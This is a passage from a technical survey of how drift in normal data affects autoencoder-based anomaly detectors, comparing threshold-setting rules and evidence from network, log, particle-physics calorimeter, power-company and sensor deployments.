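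The data in that ablation did not drift, so the ablation shows which level works on stationary streams, but not whether a moving threshold copes with change. One standard deviation also suits a measure such as G-mean, the study's main one, better than it suits a person who has to read the alarms. If the errors followed a chi-squared distribution, 100,000 inputs with 1,000 anomalies would produce at least about 12,000 false alarms, and at most about one alarm in thirteen would be real.

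### Extreme-value thresholds

An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 inputs would need far more than 10,000 recent scores to estimate the threshold directly. The method in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) extrapolates from fewer scores. It relies on a theorem that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale β and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

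The method takes n initial scores, sets t to a high quantile such as the 98th percentile, fits β and ξ to the N excesses over t, and computes the threshold that a new score should exceed with probability q:

T = t + (β/ξ) · [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1].

With 1,000 scores there are 20 excesses, so for q = 0.001 the ratio qn/N is 0.05. T is then t + 3.0β if ξ is close to 0 and t + 4.1β if ξ is 0.2. A small error in the shape ξ, which is fitted to only 20 points, can therefore change T considerably.

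SPOT, the streaming version, handles each new score in one of three ways. If the score exceeds T, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the score out of all later estimates. If it lies between t and T, SPOT adds the excess over t to its collection and refits the curve. If it lies below t, SPOT only adds one to the count of scores. SPOT assumes the scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so it refines a threshold but does not follow drift.

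DSPOT, the version of SPOT for drift, subtracts the average of the last d scores that raised no alarm and applies SPOT to the differences. This assumes that the fluctuations around the moving average stay the same. Reconstruction errors tend to violate that assumption, because their spread grows with their mean. In the example with 20 degrees of freedom and a doubled variance, perfect tracking of the mean would cut the false alarm rate from 54% to about 9%, still nine times the target, until the refitted tail reflected the new spread.

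Leaving flagged scores out of the estimates protects them from anomalies, but it can also prevent the detector from adapting when normal data changes. After a fivefold rise in variance, again with 20 degrees of freedom and q = 0.001, about 98% of normal scores would lie above SPOT's threshold. SPOT would flag all of these scores and use none of them to update its estimates. DSPOT has the same weakness after an abrupt jump, since it does not update its moving average on flagged scores.

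Siffer and colleagues tested DSPOT on magnetic-field readings taken by a satellite in 1995. The readings had peaks above the trend for the first 8,000 minutes and mostly below it afterwards, but the upper threshold stayed high because DSPOT kept every earlier peak. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. In their network test, on captures made in August 2012, SPOT detected 86% of attack traffic with just under 4% false positives at q = 0.0001. The false positive rate is not comparable with q, because q applies to 50-millisecond windows and the false positive rate to individual traffic flows. They flagged every flow in a window that raised an alarm, so an operator who read q as the false alarm rate for the flows people investigate would greatly underestimate that rate.

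*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested the calibration of extreme-value thresholds for a detector that models normal data as a mixture of Gaussians, using held-out data with no deliberate drift. On four datasets with few dimensions, the alarm rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% for a target of 1%, and between 0.01% and 0.16% for a target of 0.1%. On the two datasets with the most dimensions, the alarm rate exceeded the target.

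### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. The simplest version sorts m held-out normal scores in ascending order and sets T to the score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the intended false alarm rate. With 150 scores and α = 10%, this is the 136th score. Deng's stricter rule uses the 142nd because its guarantee applies to the particular held-out set in use, while the conformal guarantee holds on average over all possible held-out sets.

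The guarantee requires the held-out scores and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and drift breaks this condition. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews recent work that treats autoencoder thresholds as conformal quantiles, including work on detecting intrusions into a car's internal network. It identifies the exchangeability requirement as the obstacle in its own setting, a network of pedestrian counters.

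One response is to give more weight to past scores that resemble current ones. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* does this with the errors of pretrained forecasting models, and the same mathematics covers reconstruction errors. If past score i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to W, the false alarm rate is at most

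α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1).

dᵢ measures how much the probability of the whole sequence of scores changes if the newest score and score i swap places. With no drift, every dᵢ is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds. The operator cannot calculate dᵢ, so the method instead chooses weights that make past scores, converted to p-values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Discounting old scores also raises the lowest alarm rate the method can support, which is 1/(W + 1). A target of 0.1% therefore needs weights that add up to at least 999, however fast the data are changing.

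Another response is to change the score. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) applies a conformal threshold to changes in its anomaly score. This makes the detector less sensitive to slow shifts in normal data, but also to faults that develop slowly. With readings taken every ten seconds, α = 0.001 means about one false alarm every three hours.

### Updating the threshold after every alarm

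Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability altogether. Their method uses a working level αₜ in place of α and corrects it after each input:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

In anomaly detection, errₜ is 1 if input t raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and T is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past scores. An alarm lowers αₜ, which raises T, and each quiet input lowers T slightly. If αₜ falls below 0, T becomes infinite until αₜ recovers. For any sequence of scores, even one that an adversary chose, the average alarm rate over N inputs then differs from α by at most

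(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γN).

With a starting level and target of 1% and γ = 0.005, this bound is 199/N. Over 100,000 inputs, the alarm rate must lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. Over 1,000 inputs, the bound is 20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee applies to averages over long runs, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee.

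The step size γ controls how quickly the threshold follows a drift and how much it jumps around. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 for forecasts of stock-market volatility with a target of 10%, and their method held that rate through the 2008 financial crisis while a fixed level did not. The same step is large for a detector with a target of 1%. Starting from αₜ = 0.01, three alarms in a row take αₜ to about −0.005, which makes T infinite for about the next 97 inputs. If those alarms were the start of an attack, the detector would miss any part of it that fell within those inputs.

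*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses a steadier method, which starts a new stage of calibration only when a test finds that the recent error rate is too far from the target.

Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) most directly test this kind of feedback on an unchanged autoencoder in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*. The Large Hadron Collider produces about 40 million collision events a second, and its first filter can keep only about 100,000 of them, or 0.25%. Their autoencoder compresses 25 numbers per event into two and scores each event by its mean squared error. They trained it on one run of real data from 2016 and replayed another lasting over 16 hours.

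As the beams lose protons, fewer collisions overlap in each event. With a fixed threshold, the share of events that the filter accepted fell steadily, even though the network received a count of the overlapping collisions as an input. Emami and colleagues then adjusted the threshold T after each batch of 20,000 events, mainly in proportion to the gap between the actual and intended acceptance rates. The rate stayed close to its target apart from chance variation, which is considerable when a batch should contain only about 50 accepted events.

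The adjusted thresholds also caught more signal events. Using simulated signal matched to the real data, Emami and colleagues measured gains of up to 25% over fixed thresholds, and up to 70% when the background was simulated too. These are the best results across the autoencoder and a simpler filter based on total energy. The fixed threshold had become too high, as in the last column of the table above, so recalibrating it increased recall. The rarity of interesting collisions also helped, because it makes the overall alarm rate nearly equal to the false alarm rate.

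### What the rules hold steady

A threshold set without labels can control only the share of all inputs that it flags. In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), a 95th-percentile threshold on autoencoder errors flagged 18,735 of 374,695 inputs, or 5%. It would have flagged 5% whether the data contained no attacks or thousands.

Suppose a rolling threshold flags the 1,000 highest-scoring of 100,000 inputs every day, and every anomaly scores above every normal input. On a day without anomalies, all 1,000 alarms are false. On a day with 500 anomalies, 500 alarms are false. On a day with 2,000 anomalies, no alarm is false, but the detector misses 1,000 anomalies that a fixed threshold might have caught.

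The intrusion study proposes dividing the errors into a low and a high cluster and putting T between them. This removes the fixed quota, but the method will find two clusters even on a day without anomalies, so the operator no longer knows what false alarm rate to expect.

**A lasting anomaly** poses a different problem, since any of the rules that learn from flagged scores will come to treat it as normal. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out exactly how much evidence it leaves behind when the threshold follows

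Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over any period shows that the number of alarms beyond the expected share equals the total change in T divided by η. If a worn bearing raises every error by δ, T eventually settles δ higher than it would have been, so the fault causes about δ/η extra alarms in total, however long it lasts.

Suppose normal errors average 1, α = 1%, η = 0.01, and the wear adds 0.5 to every error. The detector raises about 50 extra alarms, then its alarm rate returns to 1% and stays there, although the bearing is still worn. If the wear instead develops gradually and raises the error by 0.00001 with each input, the alarm rate settles at 1.1%. On 100,000 inputs a day, that is 1,100 alarms instead of 1,000, even though the average error rises by 1 every day.

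The 100 extra alarms are easier to detect than they seem. If alarms were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 31. But each alarm raises T and makes the next one less likely, so Atarmla's formula gives a standard deviation of only about 4 if the errors are chi-squared with 20 degrees of freedom. An operator who knows this can tell from the count that T is climbing, but not whether the cause is wear or harmless drift.

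Atarmla also proves a limit on all detectors. If a detector must tolerate normal drift of up to v per step in either direction, it cannot reliably detect a fault that grows by up to 2v per step. A fault that grows by 2v while normal scores fall by v produces the same readings as a harmless rise of v, which the detector must tolerate.

A detector can keep its false alarm rate within a target without labels, but it loses some recall. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows this for detectors that work on features of images, text and documents. Thresholds fixed on training data with a target false alarm rate of 10% gave 19.4% on later normal data. The paper's method instead estimates an upper limit π on the share of anomalies in the stream and sets T to flag at most α(1 − π) of all inputs, where α is the target rate. If π is a valid upper limit,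 the false alarm rate among normal inputs cannot exceed α, even if every alarm is false. In 1,695 tests affected by drift, the false alarm rate averaged 4.2%, well below the target, and the method kept a median of 67% of the recall of a threshold set with labels.

Part of that loss is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose 5% of a stream are anomalies that look exactly like the most extreme 10% of normal inputs. The anomalies and those extreme normal inputs together make up 14.5% of the stream. The same stream could arise with no anomalies if normal data had drifted towards that extreme, and a detector with a target of 10% could then flag only 10 of those 14.5 percentage points. Without labels, the detector can't distinguish the two cases, so it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the anomalies. With a target of 1% and anomalies that look like the most extreme 1% of normal inputs, the same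 argument caps recall at 17%.

Labels remove this ambiguity, but someone has to supply them. *SALAD* (Nixon, Sedky and colleagues, 2024) chooses the autoencoder threshold that would have classified recent labelled traffic most accurately. It searches between a running average of the errors, weighted toward recent ones, and the largest error so far. On two collections of network attacks, from 1999 and 2015, it matched two standard classifiers that received every label while using labels for 20% of the traffic. At 100,000 inputs a day, someone would have to inspect 20,000 of them. Nixon and colleagues also warn against raising T just because false alarms increase, since the detector may then miss more attacks.

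**A lost ranking** can't be repaired by any of these threshold rules, with or without labels. In the two-sensor example, a threshold of about 0.033 gives 1% false alarms before the technician's recalibration but flags 95% of normal readings after it. A rolling quantile rises to about 0.216 and restores the 1% rate. It also catches 97% of cases of fault A, which pushes the readings further in the same direction as the recalibration. It catches almost no cases of fault B, which pushes the readings back towards the old diagonal, where the model reconstructs them well. Lowering T enough to catch half of the fault B cases would flag more than 99% of normal readings, so the operator needs a different model.

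## Evidence from long records and systems in service

To learn how often drift hides real anomalies, as it hid fault B, researchers need several years of normal data and known anomalies from the same years. They can then compute a detector's AUC long after its training ended. Few public records contain both kinds of data, and the longest comes from Kyoto University.

### Ten years of network traffic

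Between November 2006 and December 2015, the university recorded traffic to 348 honeypots, which are machines that imitate ordinary computers in order to attract attackers. Honeypots start no connections of their own, so almost everything that reaches them is hostile. The normal traffic in the record comes from one additional machine on the same network, which ran a mail server and a DNS service for a single domain. (DNS translates domain names into network addresses.)

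Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, used this record to test how detectors' performance changes over time. They trained each detector on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010 and never updated it. They then measured its AUC on other connections from the same years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015. Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent in each direction. The test sets keep each year's original ratio of attacks to normal traffic.

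The table compares the autoencoder with three other methods. Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to map normal inputs close to a single point, and it scores an input by its distance from that point. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to inputs that it separates from the rest in a few splits. XGBoost builds decision trees and is the only one of the four trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. In their main comparison, Dragoi and colleagues replaced the duration and the two byte counts with categories, or bins, that are wider for larger values. The last two rows show the results with the original numbers.

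| Method | AUC, 2006–2010 | AUC, 2011–2013 | AUC, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| XGBoost (with labels) | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, no bins | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.308 |
| Isolation forest, no bins | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.328 |

With binned inputs, the autoencoder was already worse than guessing in 2011–2013. In 2014–2015, a randomly chosen attack had a lower reconstruction error than a randomly chosen normal connection about four times out of five.

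An AUC this far below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs. This happens when normal inputs shift to regions the model reconstructs badly, when anomalies shift to regions it reconstructs well, or both. Dragoi and colleagues found both shifts when they measured the distance between samples from different years as the effort needed to move one set of points onto the other. The normal traffic of 2014–2015 lay far from that of the training years, while the attacks of 2014–2015 lay close to it. A model trained only on the early years therefore reconstructed the late attacks better than the late normal traffic.

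The type of service and the number of bytes the sender transmitted had changed most. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one cause was a jump in the share of DNS traffic, from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. DNS lookups normally use the UDP protocol, and Han and colleagues found that UDP connections in the same record made up about 1% of the total in 2006–2010 and more than 85% in 2014–2015. The percentages differ because the two papers count different things, but they probably describe the same event.

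This is the same situation as fault B, but on real data. Reversing the score would raise the autoencoder's result for the last period from 0.200 to 0.800, but it would also lower its result for the first period from 0.810 to 0.190. An operator would need labelled attacks to know when to reverse the score.

XGBoost, which was trained on labelled attacks, collapsed too. Its AUC was almost perfect until 2013 but ended well below 0.5. In every row of the table, AUC fell by between 0.58 and 0.62 from the first period to the last. Among the supervised methods that Dragoi and colleagues tried, the three with the best results in the first two periods had the worst in 2014–2015. A support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, started lower, at about 0.90, but ended at 0.56. Without bins, ECOD and COPOD, two simple methods that score how extreme each feature value is, also ended at about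 0.60, although neither had exceeded 0.80 in the first period. An AUC of 0.60 is still too low to be much use.

The results by period also don't show how sudden the change was. Dragoi and colleagues gave yearly figures for another detector, a small BERT-type language model that hides some of a connection's features and scores the connection by how badly it predicts them. On the complete record, its AUC was 0.91 in 2011, 0.90 in 2012 and 0.87 in 2013, then 0.24 in 2014 and 0.39 in 2015. An operator who checked the AUC once a year would have seen little reason to act until the model had failed.

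### What the Kyoto result depends on

Four other detectors fell almost as far as the autoencoder in 2011–2013, to AUCs between 0.449 and 0.542, though deep SVDD still reached 0.870. When Dragoi and colleagues gave the autoencoder durations and byte counts as ordinary numbers, its AUC in those years was 0.868, only 0.028 below its starting level.

They had introduced the bins because the BERT model needs a fixed vocabulary, and applied them to every method to keep the comparison fair. They suggest that binning makes rare categories more frequent in later data, which leaves the models less certain. Whatever the cause, the 0.441 figure mostly reflects how they prepared the data. The autoencoder without bins stayed useful for three years after its training data ended, then failed, as did nearly every other method.

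The benchmark also limits how far the result extends because all its normal traffic came from one small server. The "normality shift" of 2014 may reflect a change in what that server did or who used it. In a company network with thousands of users, such a change in one machine would affect only a small part of the normal data. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that normal traffic in a honeypot setup is not very varied, and that the attack labels come partly from security software, which may have missed some attacks. When they trained the BERT model on data containing mislabelled attacks, its performance still dropped over time.

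Attacks make up 89.5% of the full record, whereas most operators would expect well under 1%. This does not directly distort the AUC, but it does distort the paper's area under the precision-recall curve for attacks, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. Random guessing would score about the share of attacks on this measure. The autoencoder with bins had fairly stable scores of 0.790, 0.730 and 0.757 in the three periods, but it did worse than guessing in the last one.

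Dragoi and colleagues also used a basic set of hyperparameters for each method and did not search for a better autoencoder. The medical tests described earlier showed that the code size alone can change AUC by half a point, so a different autoencoder's performance might have declined more or less over time. The benchmark has no thresholds, so it does not show whether a threshold set in 2010 would have given the intended alarm rate in 2012, when the ranking without bins was still good.

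Later researchers have reused the record, but their results are hard to check directly against the benchmark's. Han and colleagues tested KitNET, a detector made of many small autoencoders, on the same traffic and found two sharp shifts, in 2011 and 2014, with slower change in between. In 2011, for example, an intrusion alarm code that had never appeared before was in about 15% of the data, and by 2014 it was gone. That code is not among the benchmark's 14 features. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) tried to reproduce Han and colleagues' data and found that the published files covered only 2007 and 2011 and had a different number of features from the benchmark. Han and colleagues' AUC figures are therefore not comparable with the benchmark's, even though both start from the same ten years of traffic. The 2025 paper uses supervised classifiers, so it adds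 no new result for autoencoders.

### Supercomputer logs

Dragoi and colleagues chose the Kyoto record after looking for others that were long enough and still challenging for existing methods. Most public collections of network attacks covered between two and 90 days. The popular time-series benchmarks were small, and existing methods already had almost perfect scores on them. Suitable records are still scarce. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) tests how to adapt detectors for tabular data, and it creates artificial shifts by clustering the normal rows so that the test set includes some unlike those in training. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but it cannot measure how often or how badly normal data drift in practice.

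System logs are the most promising alternative. Dragoi and colleagues tested LogAnomaly, a detector for sequences of log messages, on logs from two supercomputers, BGL and Thunderbird, which cover 214 and 244 days. On Thunderbird, its score stayed between 71% and 76%. On BGL, it fell from 67% or 68% in the first months to 45% or 35% in the last, depending on which program had sorted the raw messages into types. In the middle months, the score was 43% or 73%, depending on the program. The preparation of the data therefore mattered about as much as the passage of time. Dragoi and colleagues concluded that these logs did not show a clear shift and left them out of the benchmark.

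In *RankShift*, Ahmed (2026) later tested a plain autoencoder on the same two systems. Its input was the count of each message type in a window of one hour (BGL) or one minute (Thunderbird). Ahmed trained it on normal windows from the first half of each record and tested it on the whole second half without any update. The list of message types came only from the first half, and all new types were counted together as OTHER. The AUC was 0.864 on BGL and 0.949 on Thunderbird, and it varied by only about 0.001 between five training runs.

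The BGL result is more informative because its normal data did change. Han and colleagues found that some normal messages appeared only after the sixth month, and that one type common in the first two months later disappeared. An autoencoder that uses message counts evidently kept most of its ranking performance despite these changes. We cannot tell how much it lost, because Ahmed did not test it on held-out data from the first half. The Thunderbird test provides little evidence about long-term drift because it used only the first ten million messages, which fill about three weeks of one-minute windows.

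Ahmed focuses on a simpler detector that compares the share of each message type with its usual share. Its AUC was 0.983 on Thunderbird and 0.699 on BGL. With a target of 5% false alarms, its actual rates were 4.6% and 3.8%, respectively. However, Ahmed calibrated the thresholds on normal windows drawn at random from the later half of each record. The results therefore show that a threshold can keep false alarms near the target when the operator has recent normal data, but they don't show how a threshold set on the first half would have performed.

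### Calorimeters at CERN

Published reports on systems in service provide less evidence than the benchmarks. No deployment described here has a record of both the false alarm rate and the recall of a reconstruction-based detector over a year or more. Usually there are no confirmed anomalies from which to calculate recall, and in some cases the operators have not published the false alarms either.

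The best-documented autoencoder in service monitors the electromagnetic calorimeter of CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. The calorimeter measures the energy of electrons and photons with 75,848 crystals, which the monitoring software groups into towers of 25. *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection System for Online Data Quality Monitoring* (CMS ECAL Collaboration, 2023) describes the system. About every 23 seconds, the software maps how many hits each tower recorded. The autoencoder reconstructs the map, and a tower with a large error may be dead or noisy. The physicists trained the network on maps from 2018 that experts had certified as good. They put it into service for the central part of the calorimeter in 2022 and for the two ends in 2023, four and five years after the training data were recorded.

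Conditions change constantly at the collider. The number of collisions that overlap in one event falls over the ten or more hours that a beam circulates, the collision energy rose from 13 to 13.6 TeV between 2018 and 2022, and the electronics age. The live maps also contain only 100 to 150 events, compared with 500 in training. The physicists deal with the known changes before the data reach the network:

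- They fit a straight line to the number of hits against the number of overlapping collisions, use it to remove that dependence, and rescale each map so that the average tower has a value of about 1.
- They add up four consecutive live maps, which brings the number of events close to that in training.

The software also divides each tower's error by the tower's average number of hits, because otherwise a dead tower in a busy region gets a larger error than one in a quiet region. It then multiplies together the error maps from consecutive intervals, three in the tests and six in service, so that lasting faults stand out from chance fluctuations in a single interval. With all the corrections, each result in service uses data from nine intervals, or about three and a half minutes.

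Multiplying the maps treats a lasting change as a fault, whereas the persistence assumption described earlier treats it as drift. Both can be sensible, because a change that lasts three minutes in one tower is probably a fault, and one that lasts three months in all the towers is probably a new operating condition. The system has no automatic rule for the longer timescale and relies on the corrections for known causes.

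The physicists set the threshold to catch 99% of artificial faults that they inserted into good maps from 2018, then measured what share of the flagged towers were healthy. For single dead towers in the central part, which are hard to spot, the share was 51% without the corrections to the errors and 4.1% with them. With a conventional rule, which compares each tower with others at the same angle to the beam, it was 90% without the time correction and 80% with it. Some of the remaining false alarms were probably real faults that the experts had missed when they certified the data.

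These figures measure the corrections on data from the training year, so they are not evidence about ageing. The evidence from service consists of examples. In 2022 the autoencoder flagged two dead towers and one that failed intermittently, a kind of fault that the existing plots can miss. Harilal, Park and Paulini (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter*, report very good performance since then, but they repeat the 2018 test figures and give no count of false alarms in service, so readers cannot calculate a rate. The system evidently stayed useful to its operators, which would be unlikely if it had flooded them with alarms.

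The autoencoder also learned the behavior of some towers that were already broken in 2018, so it no longer flags them. This spares the operators repeated alarms about known problems, but after a repair, a healthy tower would no longer match what the autoencoder learned.

A similar but much larger change happened in the neighboring calorimeter, which measures hadrons (particles such as protons). During 2018, a 40-degree sector at one end of it lost power, and by 2022 it was working again. Julson, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring*, used this episode to test an autoencoder on recorded data. They trained it on a single run from 2018 and tested it on that year's other runs, which cover 21 days, and on 20 runs spread over 139 days of 2022. They created known anomalies by multiplying the hits in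 one randomly chosen cell by a factor, such as 0 for a dead cell or 0.8 for a slightly weak one.

Their score differs from the mean squared error in a way that turned out to matter. For each cell, they take the signed difference e between the reconstruction and the input, add it up over five consecutive maps, and compare the total with what is usual for that cell:

Z = |(e₁ + … + e₅) − 5μ| / (√5 · σ).

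Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cell's errors on clean data. The detector divides all the Z values by the largest one and raises an alarm if the two largest scaled values differ by more than 0.3.

| Situation | False alarm rate | Dead cells missed | Slightly weak cells missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run as training | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| All runs, nothing updated | 7.9% | 45.1% | 75.3% |
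| All runs, μ and σ updated | 0.7% | 0.3% | 13.7% |

Without any update, the detector missed almost half of the dead cells, mostly because of the 2022 data. For the fix in the last row, Julson and colleagues ran the old network on clean maps from each new run and recalculated μ and σ for every cell, without changing the weights.

This repair goes further than moving the threshold T. A cell in the revived sector has a large error in every map, but the error is nearly constant, so a new μ removes it, and a fault in that cell stands out again from the new usual value. The same method would also detect fault B in the two-sensor example. After the recalibration, the signed errors of normal readings average 0.3 on one sensor and −0.3 on the other. Fault B brings both back to zero, which is about 4.2 standard deviations from the new average, exactly as far as the fault lay from normal before the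 drift. The ordinary score ranks fault B below normal readings because squaring and averaging the errors discards their signs. An operator who keeps the separate errors can sometimes recover a ranking that is lost in the single score, without training a new model.

Someone has to certify clean data from each new run before the detector is reliable, and any fault already present at that point becomes part of μ. In the test, the clean maps came from the same runs as the test maps, which is the most favourable case. The artificial faults also affected only one cell at a time.

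In the 2018 runs, the false alarm rate tended to fall as the model aged, while the share of missed faults rose. Julson and colleagues had used the gap between the two largest values to detect faults, because a single threshold gave too many false alarms on data from other runs. When an ageing model has large errors everywhere, no cell stands out and the detector classifies everything as normal. Operators who judged the detector by its false alarm rate would have thought it was improving. Julson and colleagues also ran several models from earlier runs together and raised an alarm if any one of them did. With μ and σ unchanged, this caught more faults than the single model but gave more false alarms.

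*Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) mentions an autoencoder that looks for bursts of noise in a calorimeter of the ATLAS experiment. In preliminary results, it also worked on collisions of heavy ions without retraining, so a fixed model can sometimes keep working after a large change in the beam. *DINAMO* (2025) instead describes a method for periods of frequent change, such as the weeks after a repair, that keeps updating its estimate of what normal data looks like. An update takes about one second in the version that uses machine learning and about one millisecond in the version that doesn't.

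### False alarms at a power company

The electricity company's logs, described at the start, provide the clearest published count of false alarms in service, although the model used, DeepLog, is not an autoencoder. Han and colleagues collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks, trained a separate model for each device, and had an analyst check the alerts. They published the counts for three devices and updated the models for two of them at week 9, using a small set of hand-labelled entries.

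| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated at week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (little change) | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update |
| B (gradual drift) | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C (system update) | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Between weeks 9 and 18, device C's false alarms stayed at the level they had reached after the system update, while device B's kept growing. On each device, the updated models produced over 90% fewer false alarms than the old models did in the same week.

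Device A's false alarms rose more than fivefold in 18 weeks, but Han and colleagues' statistical test for drift found no shift in either week 9 or week 18, so they left the model alone. That was probably the right decision, since a total of 79 false alarms is manageable. But an operator who relies on the test alone would not notice a slow rise in false alarms like this one.

For one device, the method picked out about 200 entries, many of them identical, and an operator labelled and explained them in about half an hour. The analysis also uncovered harmless causes that nobody had recorded, such as staff who started a service for a legitimate reason and forgot to close it. Maintenance records therefore will not always explain a rise in the errors.

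The logs contained no confirmed attacks, so Han and colleagues could not measure recall. The lower false-alarm counts therefore do not show that the updated models would still catch attacks, since a detector that accepted everything would also have had few false alarms.

### Vibration sensors and wind turbines

Drift can begin on the day a detector is installed. Ren, Anicic and Runkler (2021), in *TinyOL*, put an autoencoder on an Arduino board, a cheap microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory, to monitor the vibrations of a small USB fan. They recorded five minutes each of the fan running normally, stuck and tilted. They trained the network on a laptop using only the normal recordings, compressing each window of 40 readings to four numbers. Errors were much higher when the fan was stuck or tilted, so a fixed threshold would have worked.

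They then put the board back on the fan, as close as they could to its original position. The reconstruction errors for normal running shifted so much that the same threshold would have produced too many false alarms. The fan and its speed had not changed, and the only difference was a small, unavoidable change in the sensor's position.

The remedy was to retrain only the network's last layer on the board itself, for 2,000 steps with one new window per step. The board did not need to store old data, and training raised the average time per window from 1.75 to 1.92 milliseconds. Afterwards, reconstruction errors during normal operation were similar to those from the original training, so the old threshold was usable again.

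However, Ren and colleagues compared only normal vibrations before and after the retraining. They did not check whether the stuck and tilted fan still had high errors. The retraining was meant to lower errors, and an autoencoder that reconstructed everything better, including faults, would also pass their test. They also knew the fan was running normally while the network trained, which an operator of a remote machine may not know. The experiment was a bench test lasting minutes, so it does not show how retraining would work on a bearing that wears out over a year.

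Industrial machines that run for years would be a better test, and wind turbines record the right kind of data, but the published evidence on drift is weak. Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, work with models that predict a turbine's normal behaviour. They note that drift is much less clear-cut in real machines than in artificial datasets, and that operators lack records of when it occurred. They propose a procedure for experts to label drift over a turbine's lifetime, so that researchers can test their methods against the labels. Until such labels exist, researchers cannot tell how many of a turbine's alarms came from drift rather than the early signs of a fault.

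Labels for normal operation can contain errors. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) trains autoencoders on several years of turbine data and uses the turbine's own record of its operating mode to decide which data are normal. Communication problems sometimes leave that record wrong, so shutdowns appear as normal operation. The study therefore also uses power output to choose the training data. Without such a check, a detector retrained on all data recorded as normal would learn to reconstruct a stopped turbine.

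## Stream experiments: updating continuously or resetting after a detected change

Wind-turbine operators seldom know when drift began, so they cannot check whether an update came at the right time or helped. Researchers can avoid this problem by building data streams in which they choose when the normal data change and which inputs are anomalous. Li and colleagues, whose threshold rule came up earlier, ran a detailed experiment of this kind on autoencoders, comparing a model whose weights stayed fixed after pretraining, a model that kept training on recent data, and a model that also started over whenever a statistical test detected drift.

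### Ten autoencoders and a vote

Their full method, VAE++ESDD, runs ten variational autoencoders side by side. As mentioned earlier, these add a penalty to the reconstruction error. The encoder produces a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation vⱼ for each code number, the decoder works from a random draw, and the score is

reconstruction error + β · ½ Σ (mⱼ² + vⱼ² − ln vⱼ² − 1).

The error is a sum of squared differences, or cross-entropy (a similar measure of mismatch) for binary inputs. Li and colleagues set β to 1. The second term is zero when every code number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A code number with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 adds 4.5 to the score, however well the decoder rebuilds the input. Like the distance in the code space described earlier, this term can reveal a point such as (100, 100), but it also reacts to harmless drift.

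The system starts with networks pretrained on 2,000 normal inputs and then works as follows.

1. **Scoring.** Each network compares the input's score with its own threshold, which is the mean plus one standard deviation of its recent scores. The system flags the input if any one of the ten networks does.
2. **Updating.** Each network has a training window whose length is random, between 1,000 and 3,000 inputs (500 and 1,500 for images of digits). Each time that many inputs have arrived, the network trains a little more on recent data and recomputes its threshold. Nobody checks whether those data are normal.
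3. **Testing.** Each network keeps about 200 early inputs as a reference and compares their scores with those of the latest 200 or so. The Mann–Whitney test counts how often a recent score is higher than a reference score, which should happen in about half of all pairs if nothing has changed.
4. **Warning.** If any network's p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance) falls below 0.01, the system starts saving inputs in a buffer. It empties the buffer if no alarm follows within 100 inputs.
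5. **Alarm and reset.** A p-value below 0.001 is a vote for drift. When all ten networks vote for it, the system discards them, trains ten new ones on the buffer, and collects a new reference window.

With 200 scores in each window, the p-value drops below 0.001 when the recent score is higher in about 59.5% of pairs. If an abrupt drift gives every new input a higher score than every old one, the warning comes after about 30 new inputs and the alarm after about 38. This is consistent with the gap of about ten inputs that Li and colleagues observed. Because the gap is so short, the new networks begin with roughly ten training examples. The time limit on warnings keeps the buffer from growing much beyond 100. A milder drift, in which the new score is higher in only 55% of pairs, would usually cause no alarm, even once the recent window contained only new data.

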